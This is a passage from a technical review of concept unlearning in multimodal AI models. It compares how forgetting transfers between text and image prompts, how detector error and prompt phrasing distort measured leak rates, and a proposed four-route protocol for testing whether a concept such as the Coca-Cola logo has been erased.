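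In the other direction, from training on images to answering text questions, every method's forgetting was more specific to the targets. However, gradient ascent on all the weights still lowered scores for related subjects almost as much as for the targets (17.3 and 18.3 points). RT on all the weights lowered scores by 20.8 points for the targets and 9.9 for related subjects.

It is unclear why forgetting carries over better from image training than from text training. Text training may tie the forgetting to the written name, which is absent from an image question. Because the passage used in image training doesn't contain the name, that training might instead make the answer itself less likely, however the question identifies the subject. Repeating the image training with an unrelated photograph, or with none, could test this. If performance on text questions fell just as much, the pictures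 would contribute little to the effect.

### The form in which the model learned the fact

Forgetting may also be uneven because a model's knowledge depends on how the model first acquired it. Testing this requires controlling how the model learns as well as how it unlearns. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 people and made 100 training pictures and 100 written descriptions of each. They taught Gemma-3-4B to name the people from the pictures alone or from the descriptions alone, then tested it on a new picture and a new description of each person.

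The names carried over only partly between descriptions and pictures. In a version of the experiment that also taught a second fact about each person, models that had learned the names from descriptions named everyone from a new description, but only 35% or 36% of people from a picture. Models that had learned from pictures named everyone from a new picture and 62% to 68% of people from a description. Guessing would give about 1%. Learning therefore transferred better from images to text than from text to images, and UNLINK-VL later found the same for forgetting.

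Larger models and more varied training examples raised accuracy on both kinds of test but hardly changed the rate of transfer. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other form had no clear effect. Extra training on pictures and captions of similar invented people helped, but training on ordinary photographs with captions didn't.

The second fact, a three-digit favourite number, shows how separate the image and text paths can be. One model learned both the name and the number from pictures. It gave the correct number every time when shown a picture of the person, but only 7% of the time when given the name. A tester who asked by name would conclude that the model had barely learned the number.

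To test unlearning, Wen and colleagues continued training with the wrong names attached to the people and measured how much accuracy on the original names fell relative to its starting level. They tried all four combinations of learning and unlearning.

| Learned from | Unlearned with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | Recall fell by similar proportions from descriptions and pictures |
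| Pictures | Pictures | Recall fell by similar proportions from descriptions and pictures |
| Pictures | Descriptions | Recall from descriptions fell, but recall from pictures fell only a little |
| Descriptions | Pictures | Recall from pictures fell more, and recall from descriptions fell less |

Unlearning affected text and image prompts about equally when it used the same type of input as the original training. When it used a different type, the model still recalled the fact best from the type it was trained on. This is the worse kind of recall to leave in place, because it was nearly perfect before unlearning.

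This result may not apply to ordinary unlearning, because replacing a name with a wrong one is closer to editing. Wen and colleagues chose this method because gradient ascent was hard to tune and badly damaged the model. Matching the form of the learning makes forgetting more consistent across text and image prompts, but it doesn't ensure that the fact is gone.

### When nobody knows where a concept came from

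This experiment suggests unlearning a concept in the form in which the model learned it, which developers can seldom do. A model trained on web data may have learned the Coca-Cola logo from articles about advertising, captioned product photographs and the backgrounds of street scenes whose captions never mention it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has none of that data. UNLINK-VL assumes the training data is unavailable and generates its forget passages from public facts.

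Access to the training data might not settle the matter either. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues printed each person's favourite number on their training pictures and trained the model only to give the name. They then compared the model's loss on pictures with the right number and pictures with somebody else's. After 100 passes through the data, the loss distinguished the two with a score of around 70%, where 50% is chance. The trace was weak, and direct attempts to extract the numbers almost always failed. Still, the model had learned something that no caption or label mentioned, so a search of the training text wouldn't have found it.

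Testing the model before unlearning could help show where it learned a name. A model that names someone from nearly every description but only a third of the pictures probably learned the name from text. This test may be less useful for famous subjects, since Qwen3-VL-8B started with almost the same accuracy on text and image questions in UNLINK-VL. However, UNLINK-VL selected subjects that the models recognized both ways, which would make the scores more alike.

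The practical alternative is to unlearn with both text and images, as *UMU-Bench* suggests. *CLEAR* reaches the same conclusion, but its results support it less clearly. It measured how much knowledge of the invented authors remained in a version of LLaVA, mostly with image-based tests. The score was 0.35 before unlearning and 0.19 for a model never trained on those authors. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with "I don't know" answers, reached 0.40 with text alone, 0.37 with images alone and 0.33 with both. DPO did best with images alone (0.23, compared with 0.28 for both). NPO scored 0.29 with text alone, but using both also erased the knowledge that should have been kept.

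The differences are also about as large as the inconsistencies within the paper. One table gives LLMU a score of 0.25 with both forms and another gives 0.33, for what seems to be the same experiment. Unlearning in both forms is still a sensible default when the source is unknown, but the mismatches that Wen and colleagues found support it more strongly than *CLEAR* does.

### Why the results conflict

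Findings conflict most on whether text-only unlearning carries over to images. Balaji and colleagues found that it transferred strongly in some cases, although attacks that changed how the text in a picture looked could easily recover what the models had unlearned. In UNLINK-VL, at most about a third of the effect carried over to the image questions.

| Experiments | Models | What the model had to forget | Effect of text unlearning on image prompts |
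|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, IDEFICS | How to comply with harmful requests | Incomplete: strong in some cases, but not against restyled text in pictures |
| UNLINK-VL | Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B | Facts about real subjects from the original training | 19% to 34% of the effect on text prompts |
| *CLEAR* | LLaVA | Invented authors, learned in fine-tuning | None for most methods that left the model usable |
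| Wen and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Names of invented people, learned in fine-tuning | Even if learned from descriptions, small if learned from pictures |

The difference probably depends more on what the model had to forget than on which model was used. Text unlearning transferred well to the plainer image attacks on LLaVA but mostly failed to transfer for the invented authors, also on a LLaVA model. The plainer attacks were pictures of written instructions, so the model could read much the same kind of request it had learned to refuse. A photograph of Taylor Swift contains no words, and the model has to recognize her before it can retrieve anything.

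Yao and colleagues also compared forms of unlearning data, using 250 examples of each on a set of memes about COVID, and their results fit this reading. After text-only unlearning, the model still answered 71.4% of the questions it should have forgotten, compared with 79.9% after image-only unlearning. Text may have worked better because a meme's message is easy to put into words, but the strongest mixtures of data usually included some examples that combined an image with text.

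The results also depend on the type of test. In Liu and colleagues' MLLMU-Bench experiments, text unlearning did better on free writing and fill-in-the-blank questions, while unlearning with images did better on multiple-choice questions about pictures. With only one of these tests, either approach could have looked better overall.

The results of Wen and colleagues and UNLINK-VL also conflict in a less obvious way. Models probably learn facts such as birthplaces mainly from text, so if the pattern from the invented people held for real ones, text unlearning should have spread evenly to image questions. It didn't, but the two studies used different tasks, unlearning methods and models. For the invented people, the model had only to recall a name from a picture or a description of their appearance, both of which convey how someone looks. UNLINK-VL's questions include the name, which gives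 no information about the person's face. An experiment that taught a model invented biographies by name or by picture, then removed them with NPO in each form, would show which difference matters.

By this account, text-only unlearning may work better on some logos than on others. A photograph of a Coca-Cola can shows the brand's name, so text-only unlearning might work on it much as it did on plain pictures of written instructions. The Nike swoosh has no letters, so a model has to recognize it as it would a face. A developer who tested text-only erasure on Coca-Cola alone could overestimate how well it works on brands with wordless logos.

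## Testing whether a concept is gone from every output

A test can overestimate how well a concept has been erased if it uses a brand that is easy to erase, easy prompts or an unreliable detector, or if it omits a route by which the model could still produce the concept. There are more ways to make these mistakes with a unified model than with a plain image generator.

### How one score per output hides a leak

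Take an invented example. A developer has erased the Coca-Cola logo from a unified model, and the true residual rates are these:

| Route | Residual rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Text-to-text | 2% |
| Text-to-image | 4% |
| Image-to-text | 45% |
| Image-to-image | 10% |

If the developer tests only with written prompts, the score is 2% for text and 4% for images. Both are under the 5% limit, so the model appears to pass. But when a user uploads a photograph of a can, the model still gives the brand's name 45% of the time. Adding photographs to the test and averaging the results for the two input types gives 23.5% for text and 7% for images. Both averages exceed the limit, but the text average is only about half the 45% rate for photographs. The average across all four combinations of input and output is 15.25%.

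A user who wants the logo can try every route once. If the routes leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.55 \times 0.90) = 53.4\%$$

The routes may not be independent, since some requests could be easy for the model on every route. Even so, the chance that at least one route leaks is between 45% and 61%. It is 45%, the worst route's own rate, if the other routes leak only when that one does. It is 61%, the sum of the four rates, if no two routes leak on the same request. To find out where a model falls in this range, a tester needs prompts about the same scene on all four routes, as UMU-Bench pairs a text question and an image question about the same fact.

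Even when leaks are rare, the chance of one grows with repeated attempts. If 2% of attempts leak the concept, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one leak.

### Detector error

A tester doesn't observe these true rates, only how often a detector reports the concept. A detector's sensitivity is the share of outputs with the concept that it flags, and its specificity is the share of outputs without the concept that it correctly leaves alone. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $f$ and true rate $r$, the expected observed rate is

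$$o = s\,r + (1 - f)(1 - r)$$

The first term counts the leaks that the detector catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{o - (1 - f)}{s + f - 1}$$

Suppose an image detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 5% of images. The true leak rate is then $0.03/0.78$, or about 3.8%. Suppose the text detector simply searches for the brand's name, catches half of the leaks, and never raises a false alarm. If it also flags 5% of text outputs, the true rate is 10%. The text leaks more than twice as often as the images, although the observed rates are the same.

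Real detectors make enough errors for this to matter. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of two detectors built on vision-language models. One was right on 83.2% of pictures of Disney characters and 82.5% of pictures in particular art styles, and the other on 85.1% and 76.1%. A specialized detector for celebrity faces has a reported accuracy of 98%. The correction above needs separate rates for misses and false alarms, which a single accuracy figure doesn't provide. If the first detector made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would report a Disney character in about 17% of the pictures from a model that could no longer draw one.

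Text scorers can be worse. *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) examined a rule that counts a multiple-choice answer as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the answer options, a model scored 87% by this rule. It scored 84% in what the researchers call a placebo test, which looked for a wrong letter instead. The rule therefore measured almost nothing about what the model knew.

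Scores based on shared wording have a similar weakness. Khan and colleagues compared a model trained on written profiles with one that had never seen them. The first model scored 0.452 on word overlap, but the second still scored 0.276 because biographies use similar phrases. When the test was whether the answer named the right person, the first model scored 0.622 and the second scored zero. For a logo, a placebo test could simply run the Coca-Cola detector on pictures of lemonade.

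Even with a perfect detector, a finite number of trials leaves uncertainty about the leak rate. If the model leaks the concept at rate $r$, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - r)^n$. For 100 trials, this chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3%, so 100 trials without a leak only rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. If the detector catches only half of the leaks, that limit rises to about 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a leak, even with a perfect detector. A hundred pictures from one prompt are weaker evidence than one picture from each of a hundred prompts, because they test only one way of asking for the concept.

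### Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests how much an erasure depends on the concept's name. Its benchmark covers 206 concepts, including 79 everyday objects and 30 brand logos. The prompts range from the plain name to synonyms and short and long descriptions. For Converse shoes, one prompt asks for black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and people checked that they fit the concepts. Each model generated 30 images per prompt.

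The table shows some of their scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, converted into residual rates. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, and MACE is designed to erase many concepts at once.

| Model | Objects, by name | Objects, long description | Logos, by name | Logos, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 94.3% | 76.8% | 42.7% | 15.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 9.9% | 10.8% |
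| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |

With MACE, the share of images without the target object fell from 98.6% when the prompt named the object to 70.5% when the prompt described it at length. MACE had the highest share of any method when the prompt named the object, but UCE had the highest when the prompt only described it.

MACE removed about three quarters of the logos that appeared from prompts that named them, but only about a third of those that appeared from prompts that described them. Logos still appeared about 10% of the time with either kind of prompt, because the unedited model (first row) rarely drew a logo from a description even before the erasure. Some of that 10% could be false alarms, which would make the true reductions larger.

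The description test is almost meaningless for celebrities because Stable Diffusion drew the right person from a long description only 7.5% of the time before any erasure. A low rate afterwards is therefore little evidence that the erasure worked. Unified models may interpret descriptions better, so these results could understate how much those models would leak erased concepts.

Wei and colleagues also measured damage to similar concepts. After MACE erased an object, the model drew unrelated objects 91.6% of the time and similar ones 79.4%, compared with about 94% for both before erasure. Some methods for erasing bicycles left the model with trouble drawing motorbikes. A test of general image quality could easily miss this damage.

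### Subclasses, translations and the rest of the picture

An erased concept can also reappear when a prompt uses a more specific name. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) grouped 79 objects into broader classes, such as cars and buses under vehicles. They combined each object with sizes, materials and colors to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red metallic car", and generated four images per prompt with each of six edited versions of Stable Diffusion.

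After a method had erased a broad class, members of that class still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six of the classes. A model that no longer drew anything for "vehicle" could still draw a car. Similarly, erasing "soft-drink logos" may do little to stop a model from generating the Coca-Cola logo. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the members one after another worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the class name.

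Erasing an object also failed to remove many of its combinations. On prompts that should have failed, the object still appeared in an average of 23% to 35% of images, depending on the method and the judge, compared with about 92% before erasure. Four models judged the images, and for each method their scores differed by less than three points. The choice of judge therefore seems to have made little difference here, although all four could share the same errors.

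After erasure, the share of images that correctly showed an object the model should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%. Sometimes a property of the erased object appeared on something else. For example, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant produced blue plants. Saha and colleagues report that this leakage increased after erasure, to between 17.13% and 26.08% across the edited models.

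Moon and colleagues tested a wider range of requests, using 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, which were celebrities, art styles, characters and kinds of unsafe content. About 10,000 of the prompts for each concept are detailed ones written by a language model. Another 5,000 are translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, because developers usually erase a concept by its English name. The last 1,000 are Ring-A-Bell attacks.

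Translated prompts matter when testing unified models because many of their language backbones can process several languages. But a tester needs the unedited model's score in each language as a baseline. Janus-Pro barely responded to Welsh image prompts even after training on Welsh text, so it would pass a Welsh erasure test even if nothing had been erased.

Their benchmark also checks whether the rest of the picture is preserved. A language model lists the other things mentioned in a prompt, and a vision-language model checks whether each one appears in the image. If the prompt asks for a can of Coca-Cola beside a sandcastle, a successful edit should remove the brand but keep the sandcastle. None of the seven methods they tested did best on all six criteria, which also include the computing resources that erasure requires.

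### New questions about real concepts

The tests above cover only generated images. Several recent benchmarks instead test the text output of vision-language models, which read images but don't generate them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks of this kind often tested a model on the same examples used to make it forget, so a model could pass by forgetting a single photograph.

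Their benchmark, GEMMU, keeps separate training and test examples for every concept, twice as many for testing as for training. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and asks about them both with a picture and by name. The researchers tuned nine unlearning methods separately on two models. These are some of the multiple-choice results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | To forget, image questions | To forget, text questions | To keep, image questions | To keep, text questions |
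|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.82% | 86.32% | 86.69% | 85.25% |
| RMU | 2.48% | 83.91% | 84.34% | 85.28% |
| SCRUB | 3.07% | 41.22% | 84.11% | 87.04% |
| Gradient difference | 13.91% | 31.10% | 56.70% | 68.09% |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original answers on the examples to forget and to stay close to them on the rest. RMU almost completely removed correct answers to image questions but left the text answers nearly untouched. Its average of about 43% on the material to forget could be misread as partial forgetting on both kinds of question. Gradient difference removed more of the text knowledge, but it also damaged what the model should have kept.

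Like the steering results for LLaVA, RMU's 2.48% is far below what guessing would give. The edit therefore probably disrupted the answers themselves, which makes the low score weaker evidence that the model no longer knows the concept.

Tuning each method separately was important. In one comparison on LLaVA-1.5, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at one learning rate, but KL Min clearly beat RMU at a rate five times as high, so a test that used the same learning rate for both could have favored either method.

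Chew and colleagues also compared real concepts with invented ones that they taught the models just before unlearning. With NPO, performance fell sharply on the invented concepts in the first pass through the data, but much more slowly on the real ones. Many experiments on forgetting faces used invented people, so they may make erasure look easier than it would be for a brand the model saw throughout its training.

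There is a simple reason to expect this difference. A developer can remove a recently taught fact by restoring the weights from before the lesson, with no loss of other knowledge. No such earlier copy exists for a concept learned in the original training. For that case, Chew and colleagues derive a lower limit on the loss of other knowledge:

$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

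Here $\gamma$ is how far the target's score must fall, and $K$ is the fastest the score can change as the weights move. The constant $\mu$ sets how quickly the penalty to other knowledge grows with distance from the original weights, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the most that knowledge could improve instead. The limit is positive when $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. The measured difference in speed is better evidence than this result, which depends heavily on the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty is a strong assumption, since it comes close to assuming that any large change does harm.

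### Clues that lead back to a person

A private person can remain identifiable even if a model no longer answers direct questions about them. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 invented people, each with 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents. Training uses direct questions about each profile. The 4,860 test questions approach the same person in other ways, such as by showing a medical record with the name removed or asking about a relative.

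The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3-VL after an attempt to remove five people with the language-only version of MMUnlearner. It includes the models' scores before training on the profiles, to allow for lucky guesses.

| Question type | 4B: never taught | 4B: taught | 4B: after unlearning | 8B: never taught | 8B: taught | 8B: after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact about the person | 10.48% | 98.57% | 44.76% | 8.10% | 98.57% | 14.29% |
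| Find the person from a fact, record or picture | 20.91% | 70.00% | 49.09% | 13.64% | 70.00% | 20.00% |
| Combine clues about relationships | 24.44% | 71.11% | 75.56% | 28.89% | 71.11% | 33.33% |
| Confirm that two items belong to the same person | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 65.00% | 77.50% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that combining clues remains an effective way to recover a person after direct questions fail. The 4B result supports this, because the model's score on questions that combine clues didn't fall at all. The 8B result supports it much less, because that model scored only slightly higher than one that had never learned the profiles. Judging from the percentages, the difference was just two of the 45 such questions about the five people. The stronger forgetting in the 8B model also reduced its success at finding facts about the other people from 100% to 64.03%, compared with 93.68%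 for the 4B model.

The last row also needs careful reading because every correct answer in it is yes. An edit that made the model answer yes more often would raise the score without strengthening any memory. In the smallest version of Qwen3-VL, the score also rose for the retained people, which fits that explanation. In the 8B model, the score rose for the people to be forgotten but fell for the retained people, so a general increase in yes answers doesn't explain that result. A better test would include pairs that belong to different people.

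Reversing the question exposed the clearest leak. Sun and colleagues tested facts that the 8B model could originally recall in both directions. After unlearning, the model could give the fact when shown the person's name in only 4% of cases, but it could name the person when shown the fact in 60%. To test a brand the same way, an evaluator would ask both what the Coca-Cola logo looks like and which brand has flowing white letters on a red background.

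### When a lower score is worse

A model can work out some answers without having learned them, so zero is the wrong target score for erasure. Khan and colleagues measured how often this happens by training a reference model on everything except the questions to be forgotten. It still answered 77% to 85% of those questions correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for models trained on them. Pushing accuracy far below the reference model's score therefore damages something other than the knowledge being erased.

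One study applied six unlearning methods to three vision-language models at different learning rates, producing 234 edited models. In 64 of these, accuracy on the material to keep fell below 70%, and many of the lowest accuracies on the forgotten material came from this group. Among the other 170, lower accuracy on the forgotten material usually meant a closer match to the reference model's scores. So this accuracy, the usual score for forgetting, can be informative, but only after checking that the model still works.

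Matching the reference model's scores did not make a model similar to it internally. Of the 170 working models, 132 moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 159 moved further away in their activations. That fits the idea that unlearning suppresses an answer instead of undoing what the model learned, although any edit that changes the weights could increase the distance in activations.

Khan and colleagues checked more directly by asking the same questions with the answer options in a different order. They trained LLaVA on several orders of each question so that it would learn the content of the answers and not just their position. On one set of science questions, the unlearned models got 25% of the questions they had missed in the original order right in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference model. On another question set, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the test did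 not always find hidden knowledge.

An earlier version of the study made the stronger claim that, of 24 questions unlearned models had failed when asked directly, 23 leaked the answer when asked in other ways. One of these ways was to suggest a wrong answer, such as a false birthplace, and count a confident "no" as evidence of knowledge. But a model that knows nothing about the person could also say no. The later comparison with a reference model is more convincing because it allows for answers the model could reach without the forgotten material.

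A developer can't practically remove every picture of Coca-Cola from the training data and retrain a large unified model just to get a reference. Instead, the developer can invent a logo, teach one copy of the model to draw and describe it, and leave another copy untaught. After the logo is erased from the first copy, that copy should behave like the second on all four routes. This would check the erasure method, but the developer would still need to test it on a real brand because invented concepts seem easier to remove.

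### A protocol for both outputs

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have erased a concept from a unified model and then tested for that concept in both its text and its images. Shakibania and colleagues come close, but their only test of the text output measures general object recognition. The benchmarks in this section each cover one output, so a full test has to combine them.

The first step is to write down the concept, its subclasses and the highest acceptable rate on each route. If the purpose calls for keeping the concept on some routes, those need a minimum rate instead. The tester then prepares prompts that name the concept and prompts that don't, with other languages and reversed questions among them:

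| Route | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | What does the Coca-Cola logo look like? | Which cola brand uses flowing white letters on red? |
| Text-to-image | Draw a can of Coca-Cola on a beach | Draw a can of the world's best-known cola on a beach |
| Image-to-text | Show a can and ask whether it is Coca-Cola | Show the can and ask who makes the drink |
| Image-to-image | Show a can and ask for "this Coca-Cola can" on a beach | Show the can and ask for "this can" on a beach |

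None of these prompts or photographs should come from the erasure training. Yes-or-no questions also need photographs of other brands, so that a model can't pass or fail by always giving the same answer.

Testers should run every prompt through the model before and after the edit and report how often the concept appears each time, because prompts that didn't produce the concept before the edit can't show that the edit removed it. For each route, people should label a sample of outputs, including some that the detector marked as clean, to estimate how often the detector misses the concept or flags it wrongly. Testers should count blank pages, repeated words and unrecognizable pictures separately from erasure.

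A separate test covers chained requests, in which the model either describes a picture and then draws it, or draws a picture and then describes it. In both cases, the tester checks the text and the picture separately for the erased concept.

Utility tests should include close neighbours of the erased concept, such as Pepsi and plain red cans, along with unrelated subjects and the other objects in each prompt. The text tests need some free writing, because in one experiment Janus-Pro kept its multiple-choice scores after losing the ability to write a sentence. A concept may also return under adversarial prompts or after a little retraining, so tests for released weights should repeat the measurements under both conditions. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats them for vision-language models after retraining and at reduced numerical precision.

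The result to report is the highest residual rate on any route or chain, with its uncertainty. Let $u_p$ be the upper end of the 95% confidence range for route $p$, after correcting for detector error. The model passes if

$$\max_p u_p \le \tau$$

With 300 independent prompts and a perfect detector, a route can leak at most eight times and still pass a test for a 5% limit on its leak rate. Testing more routes doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because the model has to pass on all of them. If one route's true leak rate is above the limit, the model can pass only when that route's test misses the problem, which happens at most 5% of the time. Each route's leak rate should appear beside the maximum so that a developer can see which route to fix.
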